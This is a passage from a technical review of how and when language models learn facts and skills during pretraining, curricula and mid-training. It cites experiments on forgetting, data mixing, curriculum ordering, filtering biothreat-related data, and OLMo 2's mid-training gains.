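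A model can also store part of a fact before it can state it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 medical terms and their code numbers. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the fact as latent knowledge if at least one was right. The model learned these facts in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. This fits the idea that facts are partly stored before they appear in a model's answers, although the experiment tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

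### How fast the gain fades

Chang and colleagues also measured how much of the gain was left as training continued without the fact. The loss between two times, t₁ and t₂, both counted in steps from the peak after the last exposure, was roughly

share of the gain lost ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its figures make sense only with base 10. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. If a is 0.2, the model loses a fifth of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. Starting from the full gain after one step, it has 80% left after 10 steps, 60% after 100, 40% after 1,000 and none after 100,000 (about 420 billion tokens).

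If a gain disappears completely before the next exposure, the gains can't add up. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a learnability threshold, an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns the fact, however long it trains. Here are their estimates, converted from logarithms:

| Model | Batch size | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.2 million tokens | 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens |
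| 1 billion parameters, later checkpoints | 4.2 million tokens | 13 to 135 billion tokens |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.26 million tokens | 2 to 9 billion tokens |

With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 40 times, at even intervals, in a training run of 4 trillion tokens.

The existence of a threshold is much less certain than the jumps and the forgetting. Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, after the exposures ended, but their estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model with the normal batch size extend the line at least ten times further. If forgetting slows down later, there may be no threshold. They say the true threshold probably differs between kinds of facts and may depend on how many related facts the text contains. They also measured only how probable the right answer was, not when a model begins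 to give it.

### When the tenth exposure comes

Suppose that a model can state a fact after ten exposures, and that we ignore forgetting. The number ten is invented. If m documents state the fact and shuffling spreads them at random, they divide the training run into m + 1 intervals with the same average length. The tenth exposure therefore comes, on average, at

10 / (m + 1)

of the way through training. That is about 1% of the way for a fact in 1,000 documents, 32% for one in 30 and 77% for one in 12. If only nine documents state the fact, a single pass through the data never provides ten exposures.

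The actual position varies around this average. The table gives the share of facts that have had ten exposures by each point in the run:

| Progress through training | Fact in 1,000 documents | Fact in 30 documents | Fact in 12 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

If a fact appears in 12 documents, the model sees it for the tenth time between 56% and 93% of the way through training in nine runs out of ten. A different data order could therefore shift when the model learns the fact by a third of the run. This may partly explain why models with different seeds disagree most on rare tokens, as Fehlauer and colleagues found.

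Forgetting makes the rarest facts even harder to learn. In a run of 4 trillion tokens, a fact in 12 documents comes up about once every 310 billion tokens, so the model may lose most of the gain from one exposure before the next. But exposures are randomly spaced, and if a few fall close together, the model could learn a fact that it would miss if they were evenly spaced.

### Counting the documents behind each answer

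Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to compare a model's accuracy on a question with the number of training documents about it. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

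The counts overstate how many documents give the answer, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers checked a sample of 300 documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. A question with a count of 30 may therefore have only about ten documents that state the answer.

Questions about obscure things might also be harder. People, unlike the models, were most accurate on questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them. Kandpal and colleagues got better evidence by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few because the original model was already bad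 at them. The second run also had 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

A fact that is rare in one collection of web text is usually rare in others. The rank correlations of document counts among five large collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so switching to another general collection would not make many rare facts common.

Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to be competitive on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. The largest models at the time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Models now train on trillions, and that data may contain each rare fact more often, so the estimate is probably too high for them.

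### Facts gained and lost along the way

Kandpal and colleagues tested only finished models. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) followed facts through training in *LMEnt*. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone and labelled its mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other things, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They could then look up which training steps included text about a given subject.

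The largest model was tested every 20,000 steps with questions from PopQA. The facts it gained or lost in each interval were counted and grouped by how many passages in that interval mentioned both the subject and the answer. The model gained 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 such passages and lost 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

The model still learned a larger share of the common facts than of the rare ones, and both gains and losses increased with frequency. Losses may have increased partly because a model can only lose facts it has learned, and it had learned more of the common ones.

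The model gained the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Chang and colleagues found that a lower learning rate slows forgetting, which may explain some of this late gain. The timing also depended on the kind of fact. The model learned fastest between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries, and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion.

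Some answers switched between right and wrong several times across the checkpoints, so the first correct answer is not a reliable sign of when the model learned any single fact.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that larger models were better at facts with at least 100 passages but hardly better at rarer ones. This seems to conflict with the improvement on rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues reported for the BLOOM models. But those models covered a far wider range of sizes, so the Wikipedia models may all have been too small to show the effect.

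### The plateau before a model can recall facts

A model also needs internal machinery for looking facts up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how this machinery forms by training small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested the models on sentences about the same people, using wordings the models had not seen for that person, so a model could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

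Learning went through three phases:

1. The model learned how common each answer is. If there are 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, a model that knows nothing about individuals can at best reach a loss of log 200, or about 5.3.
2. The loss stayed at this level. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people, almost in proportion to their number.
3. The model began to connect individual people with their attributes.

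The plateau may last longer with more people because each person appears less often in training. Until the model has been trained on several biographies of the same person, it gets little training signal to link a birthplace to that person.

The model still changes internally during the plateau. To recall a birthplace, it has to combine the parts of a name, look up what it has stored about that person, and pass the right attribute to the position where it makes its prediction. Attention heads handle the first and last steps. Until they work properly, the training update after a wrong guess about the birthplace mostly changes how the model handles other words in the sentence and does little to improve what it has stored under the name.

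Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training new models with attention patterns copied from an earlier model. The new models had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau. They learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with patterns from before any training, probably because the early model's attention was on the kind of attribute and not on the name.

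The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The model could apparently develop its recall mechanism on the common people and then use it for the rest, although it took longer to learn the rarest ones. Ordinary web text also mentions some people and places far more often than others. A large language model may therefore develop this mechanism on the famous ones, and it would not need another plateau to learn a rare fact that appears later.

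As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in their training data. A confident answer to an obscure question is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the fact.

### When the share of the data is too small

Models sometimes fail to learn facts that are repeated during training if those facts make up too small a share of the text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary educational web pages and varied the biographies' share of the training text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on four times as many biographies, its accuracy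 rose from almost zero at a share of 30% to 80% at a share of 40%.

They then kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model for much longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero. The exposures came about 170 million tokens apart on average, far more often than any threshold estimated by Chang and colleagues would require. Forgetting between exposures is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although those estimates come from larger models.

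Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, and it reduces its average loss most by using its capacity where each unit helps most. Let r be the biographies' share of the text. An extra unit of capacity lowers the loss on biographies by v or the loss on web pages by w. Storing biographies is worthwhile only if

r · v > (1 − r) · w

The value of v depends on how often each fact appears. If the same share of text covers twice as many people, learning about one of them helps with half as many predictions. When Gu and colleagues removed some biographies at random, the remaining ones appeared more often in training, and the model memorised more biographies in total.

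As a model grows, w falls, because a large model has already learned the most useful things about web pages. If the reducible loss on web pages is proportional to M^−α, where M is capacity and α is a positive constant, then w is proportional to M^−(α+1). The share of the text that biographies must make up to be learned therefore falls with model size, roughly as a power law.

Capacity also affects how long learning takes. As the share r fell from 80% to 40%, the number of steps needed grew in proportion to 1/r, much like the 1/p rule of the quantization model. Below 40% it grew much faster, and at 25% the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the larger shares predicted. So although the domino effect can help a model learn rare skills sooner, a lack of capacity can delay them or prevent the model from learning them at all.

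These biographies are an extreme case, because every attribute is random and none helps the model predict another. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when a model had to learn to calculate the slope of a line. They also found a threshold in the share of the training text made up of biographies, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. So if a small model shows no sign of some hazardous knowledge, a larger model trained on the same text may still have it.

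### Hazardous biology in two training phases

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents from the training text keeps a model from acquiring knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, questions with answers, and Wikipedia.

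The filter had two versions. The strict one removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which was 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in annealing. The looser one passed these documents to a small classifier and removed only those it flagged, about 5% of all documents in annealing.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge without being hazardous itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its multiple-choice questions, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that does not show the options and instead compares the probabilities the model gives each answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

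| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they could not see the answer options. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because a model can still answer some of the remaining questions by elimination. On MMLU, they scored between 43.2% and 44.8%, close to the unfiltered model's 44.9%.

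The filtered models seem to have lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them. They did well on open-book questions, which come with a passage containing the answer. Having seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology doesn't seem to explain their lower scores either. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one filtered model and the unfiltered model extra practice with the format, both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

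This is good evidence that the models' knowledge came from the removed documents, but it doesn't show which phase supplied it. All the filtered models in the table had a filter in both phases. Changing the filter's strictness in one phase moved the scores by less than three points, and not always in the same direction. With 868 multiple-choice questions, the standard error of a score is about 1.6 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. To separate the phases' effects, researchers would need one model with a filter only in pretraining and another with a filter only in annealing.

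Both phases contained a good deal of relevant text. The most lenient filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents (about 3.9 million) and 2.02% of the annealing documents (about 1.8 million). Pretraining had more of these documents in total, but they appeared almost five times as often per token in the unfiltered annealing data. If repeated exposure at short intervals helps a model keep rare facts, the annealing phase could matter more than its length suggests.

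The main results are scores for finished models, so they don't show when the models learned the knowledge either. But O'Brien and colleagues have released checkpoints from just before annealing, both with and without filtering, and earlier checkpoints for most of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can run the same test on them. Comparing the unfiltered model's scores before and after annealing would show how much it gained in this last phase, but not how much of the gain came from new facts rather than the lower learning rate.

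Scores would probably rise gradually from checkpoint to checkpoint, because some of the facts tested appear in far more documents than others. Suppose that a third of the questions depend on facts in 1,000 documents, a third on facts in 30 and a third on facts in 12, and that ten exposures are enough to learn a fact. The model could then answer about a third of the questions a tenth of the way through training, two-thirds halfway through, and 85% after four-fifths of the run. At the halfway point, it would have learned almost none of the rarest facts. If the relevant documents were concentrated in the annealing data, it would have learned even less by then.

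## Can the order be changed by rearranging the training data?

Rearranging the training data can change when a small model learns a skill, and it can speed up training for a while. Its effect on what the model can do at the end is less certain. With a curriculum, which is a deliberate order or changing mixture of training data, a model could learn division early and still finish with the same scores as one trained on shuffled text. Studies of curricula often treat the effects on timing, speed and final ability as a single result.

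The order of the training data is also different from its mixture, which is how much of each kind of data it contains. If a developer doubles the amount of arithmetic in the data, a model will probably learn arithmetic sooner, whatever the order. Many experiments change both order and mixture, so researchers need a further comparison to tell which one mattered.

### How Skill-It finds out which skills help each other

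*Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill as a behaviour with its own set of examples, where training on some of the examples must lower the loss on the rest.

They then ask whether learning one skill helps a model learn another. To test whether writing questions in English helps with writing them in Spanish, one could train a model on Spanish examples only and a second copy on half Spanish and half English. If the second copy needs no more examples in total to reach the same loss on Spanish, they draw an arrow from the English skill to the Spanish one. The test is demanding because each English example replaces a Spanish one.

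Training on related tasks can help a model learn some skills from fewer examples. One model trained on equal parts of four tasks: writing and answering questions in English and in Spanish. Its loss on writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task, even though it saw a quarter as many Spanish question-writing examples.

The arrows between all the skills form a graph. If every skill helps every other, or none helps any other, there is no useful order to find. How full the graph is depends on how one divides the data:

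| Data | Divided by | Share of possible arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of instructions | Type of instruction, such as "list" or "edit" | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | Type of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law, a set of legal texts | Source | 3.9% |

Testing every skill alone and every pair of skills is slow, since 23 skills would take 276 training runs. A faster method, which takes 23 runs, trains a model briefly on each skill and draws an arrow from that skill to every other skill whose loss falls. The percentages in the table come from the faster method, which is a weaker test. An arrow shows that training on one skill helps another a little, but not that the first skill's examples are as useful for learning the second skill as that skill's own examples.

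The arrows also don't follow the logical order of the skills. Chen, Roberts and colleagues tested this on LEGO, a set of puzzles such as "a = 1, b = not a, c = b, d = not c, e = d", with the statements in scrambled order. Each skill is giving the value of one variable in the chain, so skill 3 is giving the value of the third. Practising skill 2 helped the model with skill 4, but practising skill 3 made almost no difference to skill 4, even though the third variable is one step closer to the fourth. In three-digit addition, practising the tens digit helped with the ones digit, even though the ones digit doesn't depend on it.

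The result can also depend on whether one counts training steps or examples of the skill being learned. In a branching version of LEGO, a model needed 2,700 steps to learn skill 4 from an even mixture of skills 2 and 4, and 2,100 steps from skill 4 alone. Adding skill 2 therefore increased the number of steps, but the model needed about a third fewer examples of skill 4, since they made up only half of the mixture. The paper describes its LEGO graph using both measures.

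### How Skill-It updates the mixture

Skill-It divides training into rounds and changes the mixture of data after each one. Its update rule is

pᵢ(t+1) ∝ pᵢ(t) · exp(η · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Lⱼ(t))

Here pᵢ(t) is the share of skill i in the data in round t, and Lⱼ(t) is the model's loss on skill j. Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from skill i to skill j, and Aᵢᵢ is the effect of skill i on itself. The constant η sets how much the shares change in response to the losses, and the new shares are scaled to add up to 1. A skill gets more data if the model is still bad at it, or at other skills it helps the model learn.

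The rule comes from an assumption about how training lowers the loss:

Lⱼ(t+1) = Lⱼ(t) · (1 − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ · pᵢ(t))

Under this assumption, the update moves the shares in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, with a penalty for moving far in one round. The update as written would add up the losses from all earlier rounds, so new losses would matter less and less. Chen, Roberts and colleagues therefore use only the losses from the most recent rounds (the last three for LEGO).

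Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two skills and that only the latest round counts. Training on skill 1 helps skill 1 with strength 1 and skill 2 with strength 0.5. Training on skill 2 helps only skill 2, with strength 1, and η is 2. If the loss on both skills is 1, the sums are 1.5 and 1, so skill 1 gets 73% of the data. When the loss falls to 0.1 on skill 1 and 0.9 on skill 2, the sums become 0.55 and 0.9. Skill 1 then gets only 33%, so most of the data has shifted from the prerequisite to the skill that builds on it.

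### How much of the gain comes from order?

On LEGO, a model with 125 million parameters reached these accuracies, averaged over five seeds. Guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | All five skills | Skill 3 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal shares, random order | 62.1% | 57.4% | 51.2% |
| Examples from easy to hard | 85.4% | 49.6% | 100% |
| Examples from hard to easy | 89.6% | 68.0% | 100% |
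| Equal shares of each skill | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Skill-It | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Skill-It beat random order by 37.2 points, but giving each skill an equal share of the data accounts for 36.4 of those points. The random data contained five times as many examples of skill 5 as of skill 1, 2 or 3, so the model had little practice on the early skills in the chain. The remaining 0.8 points are about as large as the variation between seeds. Skill-It's changing mixture had more effect on how fast the model learned. Halfway through training, its average accuracy was at least 8.3 points above that of every other method, including equal shares.

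The model trained from easy to hard always got the fifth variable right while still guessing at the third. It may have reached this inverted order by learning a shortcut. The value of the last variable depends only on the starting value and the number of "nots" in the puzzle, so a model can work it out without following the chain. Training from hard to easy also led to 100% accuracy on the fifth variable, so starting with easy examples can't be the reason. Both methods begin with a small part of the data and gradually add the rest, so the model sees some examples more often than others.

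The results on ordinary language are even weaker evidence about order. On 23 types of task from Natural Instructions, training with Skill-It gave an average loss 3.2% lower than training with random sampling. A model with 3 billion parameters also did better after 1 billion tokens of a Skill-It mixture than after 3 billion tokens divided evenly among the sources, though by less than a percentage point. In both experiments, however, the algorithm ran for only one round, so it set the mixture at the start and never changed it. The models had also already been pretrained, and a new model might learn the same skills in a different order.

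Skill-It also needs someone to divide the data into skills beforehand. When the researchers tried to recover the five LEGO skills automatically, their best method put 61% of the puzzles in the right group. It grouped puzzles whose losses changed in similar ways over ten training runs.

Several later methods also adjust the mixture during training. Choi and colleagues, who replayed a small model's sequence of mixtures for a large one, describe some of them, including ODM, which shifts data towards the sources that have recently been most useful. Aioli (2025) puts several methods into one mathematical framework and adds a new one. TiKMiX (2025) estimates how much each group of documents influences the model and updates the mixture from time to time. Other methods search for a good fixed mixture. According to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), one such method,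 Olmix, recalculates the mixture as developers add datasets but leaves changes during a run to future work.

### Does easy-to-hard text speed up training?

The best evidence that a curriculum can speed up pretraining comes from Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained over 200 models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of web text, and compared average scores on eight standard tests. They used six measures of difficulty:

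- how well a compression program can shrink the text
- the variety of its vocabulary
- its score on a readability formula, Flesch Reading Ease
- its length in tokens
- the average number of tokens per word
- its perplexity according to another language model

They also tried several kinds of order. The strictest sorts all the text from easy to hard. A paced order divides the text into ten groups by difficulty, shuffles each group, and moves from one group to the next. An interleaved order goes from easy to hard ten times, with a tenth of the training tokens each time. These were some of the largest savings compared with shuffled text:

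| Order | Measure of difficulty | Fewer steps to match the shuffled model's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Vocabulary | 17.9% |
| Strict | Length | 27.5% |
| Paced, equal groups | Vocabulary | 31.7% |
| Paced, equal groups | Compression | 39.5% |
| Interleaved | Length | 23.5% |
| Interleaved | Compression | 41.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report savings of 18–45%, but the 45% is for reaching 99.5% of the best score. The savings also depend on choosing a good combination. Interleaving helped consistently with only two of the six measures. Sorting by perplexity helped early on, but scores fell later, perhaps because the text with the highest perplexity was often just noisy.

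With a strict order, most of the benefit came in the first 4 billion tokens, and the models finished with scores similar to or slightly higher than those of the model trained on shuffled data. This result is expected if a curriculum mainly changes how soon a model learns.

Part of the gain came from the choice of text. Partway through a sorted dataset, a model has not yet seen the hardest text, some of which may be junk. To check whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues took three sorted runs that had peaked early, shuffled the text that came before each peak and trained new models on it. These models did better than the ordinary shuffled model but not as well as the sorted ones, so both leaving out the hardest text and sorting the rest helped. In six of the most successful settings, the benefit also held up on average over three runs.

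The model trained on text sorted by readability may have started with the hardest text. Flesch Reading Ease gives higher scores to easier text, and the method sorts from low scores to high, so this would have happened if the researchers sorted by the raw score. It would also explain why this model began behind the shuffled one and was still catching up late in training. With a schedule that took about a quarter of the tokens from the last of the ten groups, it finished 1.6% ahead, but that schedule also changed the mixture, so the gain can't be due to order alone.

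All these models were weak. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 19% on the harder ARC science questions and 18% on OpenBookQA, another science test, where guessing would score about 25%. Its average over the eight tests was about 47%. Reaching that level sooner means learning some basic skills sooner, but it doesn't show that a curriculum would help models learn advanced mathematics faster.

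### Does the order change the finished model?

Zhang and colleagues also used a curriculum as a warm-up, training first on sorted text and then on shuffled text. After 10 billion tokens of each, the model that started on text sorted by vocabulary was up to 3.5% ahead of one trained on shuffled text throughout. The gain was up to 3.2% for models with 1 billion parameters and 2.0% for one with 3 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter model was still about 3.1% ahead when they continued training it to 100 billion tokens.

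These gains lasted well beyond the sorted phase, but the larger models were far from fully trained. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 13 per parameter, compared with more than 500 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Zhang and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, whereas developers normally lower it towards the end of training.

Elgaar and Amiri trained for much longer and found that the effects had largely disappeared in their larger models. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, in random order or sorted by one of three measures. The first was the average age at which people learn the words, and the second was the average frequency of the words. The third, verb variation, is

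number of different verbs / √(total number of verbs)

A passage with 16 verbs, 12 of them different, scores 3. Each model trained on the same passages, so only the order differed. The finished models were then compared on parts of the BLiMP grammar test.

One part contains pairs such as "Ann found the vase that Tom broke" and "Ann found what Tom broke the vase". Another tests phrases such as "at least", which sound wrong in "No boy ate at least two apples". These are the final scores:

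| Parameters | "What" sentences, random order | Sorted by verb variation | "At least" sentences, random order | Sorted by word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

Sorting by verb variation raised the score on the "what" sentences by about 9 points on average, but almost all of the gain was in the three smallest models. It also lowered the score on the "at least" sentences by about 13 points on average, so it was not a better order for grammar in general. Sorting by frequency lowered the "at least" score by about 14 points on average, but raised it slightly at 410 million parameters.

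Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the differences were large, so the effect of order looks bigger here than it would on a typical test. The scores are also noisy. With random order, the 160-million-parameter model beat the 410-million one by almost 10 points on the "at least" sentences.

Sorting seemed to protect the smallest models from getting worse late in training. When the data was in random order, their loss began to rise again, and their output layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities, came to depend on fewer directions. Models trained on sorted data largely avoided the change in the output layer. Results were similar across the orders after 10 to 60 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed this. The differences mostly disappeared in models with 410 million parameters and did not reappear in additional runs with 1 billion parameters.

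The direction of sorting also mattered. A 31-million-parameter model lost much of the advantage on a set of eight general tests when it was trained on the passages with the highest verb variation first.

It is harder to tell what helped the models. Sorting by verb variation puts lists and markup first, and sorting by frequency puts rare words and computer code first. Code is easy to predict, so the text can still run from easy to hard for a model, though not for a child. But sorting by any of the three measures also changes when the model sees each source, such as GitHub or medical abstracts. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of source, researchers would have to sort the text within each source.

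The 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Zhang and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter model are similar in size, but only the second clearly benefited by the end of training. The two studies used different measures of difficulty and different tests, and Zhang and colleagues returned to shuffled text after the warm-up. The long warm-up experiment also needs repeating with other seeds before it can outweigh the Pythia results. So far, there is good evidence that order changes a finished model only for models with up to about 160 million parameters, and changing the order can make those models worse as well as better.

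### Training in school order

A curriculum can also make a model forget. In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) built a training set around what children learn up to about age 10. They took more than 1,300 abilities from an American early-childhood framework and the Cambridge primary curriculum, and divided them into five stages. They then used the language model Gemma 3 to write 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and instructions that teach these abilities.

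Gemma also judged which abilities are prerequisites for others, on a scale from 1 to 5. The resulting graph therefore differs from Skill-It's, which comes from training experiments. Most arrows run from earlier stages to later ones, but some are clearly wrong, such as one from a later English skill to an earlier science skill.

Kalyan and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters either on the stages in order or on the same text shuffled together. Those trained in order did better on later stages and worse on earlier ones. They forgot most in areas that few later abilities depend on, such as physical development and digital literacy. They may have retained other early skills better because the later stages also used them.

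The models could have scored better on later stages because they built on what they had learned before, or because models do best on whatever they were trained on most recently. Training on the stages in reverse order would help to distinguish these explanations. If the models then scored best on the stages that originally came first, recency would be the likelier explanation.

### Has a curriculum changed when particular skills appear?

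Experiments have changed the order on artificial tasks. Models learned the LEGO skills sooner with Skill-It than when each skill got an equal share of the training data. Experiments with parity puzzles and comparisons of countries changed the order or timing of learning by changing how often each task appeared.

The evidence from ordinary text is indirect, because an average score that rises sooner doesn't show which skills the model learned first. Elgaar and Amiri studied broader stages, using the same kind of weight-based states as van der Wal and colleagues. The smallest models went through the same states however the text was sorted, and only the time spent in each state differed. The order of individual skills could still have changed within a state.

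Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest using their 91 small tests to monitor whether a model is learning skills ahead of or behind schedule. The same tests could show whether a curriculum changes the order in which a model learns skills. Researchers would run them on checkpoints from sorted and shuffled training, using several seeds for each. The curriculum has changed the order only if the order in a sorted run differs from that in a shuffled run by more than the orders in two shuffled runs differ from each other.

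A stronger intervention is to hold back the text that teaches a skill. LittleLearner, the model trained only on elementary-school text, never became good at algebra. It would presumably have learned algebra late if its developers had added algebra text at the end of training. Developers already do something similar when they save much of their specialised data for the last part of training.

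## How do mid-training and annealing change when skills appear?

Some skills appear mostly in the last 1% or 2% of a model's training tokens, because developers hold back the data that teach those skills until then. After 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 24% of the problems on a school mathematics test. After mid-training on a mixture of 50 billion tokens, it solved 68%. Its scores on two tests of common sense rose by less than three points.

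### What developers change late in training

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys published recipes and describes three changes during mid-training. The data shift from ordinary web pages towards selected web pages, code, mathematics, instructions with answers, and synthetic textbooks. The learning rate falls, often to almost zero, which researchers call annealing. The context length, or how much text the model can take in at once, grows from a few thousand tokens to tens of thousands or more.

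Recipes vary widely. Qwen3 trained on 30 trillion general tokens, then on 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and then on hundreds of billions of tokens of longer text. MiniCPM, a small model, annealed on only 20 billion tokens.

Other developers change the mixture several times. SmolLM2's first 6 trillion tokens were web pages and code, with no separate mathematics data. Mathematics made up 5% of the next 2 trillion tokens, 10% of the following 2 trillion, and 14% of the last trillion before the context extension. If mathematical skill appeared only in this model's later checkpoints, the schedule would be an obvious reason.

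A longer context can also make a skill appear. A model that can take in only 4,000 tokens can't answer a question about page 60 of a report, even if it handles short texts well.

### Why late data can leave a stronger mark

At a low learning rate, each batch moves the weights less, so one might expect late data to matter less. But the batches that follow also move the weights less, so they erase less of what the model has just learned. A simplified model with a single weight, w, shows how these effects combine. Suppose that each batch pulls w towards a value x:

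new w = w + η · (x − w)

Here η is the learning rate. A batch's share in the final value of w is its own η multiplied by (1 − η) for every later step. The table compares a constant rate of 0.01 with a rate that falls in a straight line from 0.01 to zero over the last 1,000 steps:

| Steps still to come | Share with a constant rate | Share with a falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
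| 500 | 0.007% | 0.14% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 0.01% |

With a falling rate, a batch halfway through the phase has over 20 times as much influence as it would with a constant rate, while the last batches have almost none. The final weight is also an average over more batches, so random differences between them cancel out better. Real networks have billions of weights that affect one another, but Chang, Park and colleagues also found that models forget facts more slowly when the learning rate is lower.

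A high learning rate can hide what a model has learned. Walsh and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 2 with four peak learning rates, the highest four times the lowest. The versions with higher rates did better at first but later fell behind. After 300 billion tokens, they lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion, and all four versions ended with nearly the same loss. Some of the improvement during annealing may therefore come from what the model had already learned.

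### OLMo 2 before and after mid-training

The final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 came from three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, Walsh and colleagues averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

The mixture changed sharply. These are the shares for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Source | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
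| Web pages | 95.2% | 47.2%, after stricter filtering |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Instructions, and questions with answers | none | 19.1% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| Academic papers | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Code | 2.1% | almost none |

The mathematics share grew about 35-fold, and most of the new material was synthetic. The model also made about one more pass through Wikipedia in this short phase, so rare facts from Wikipedia came up again shortly before training ended.

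Here are scores before and after mid-training for three sizes:

| Test | 1 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
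| AGIEval (exams) | 24.5 → 36.3 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| MMLU (exams) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exams) | 11.1 → 16.1 | 27.4 → 31.0 | 38.5 → 43.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
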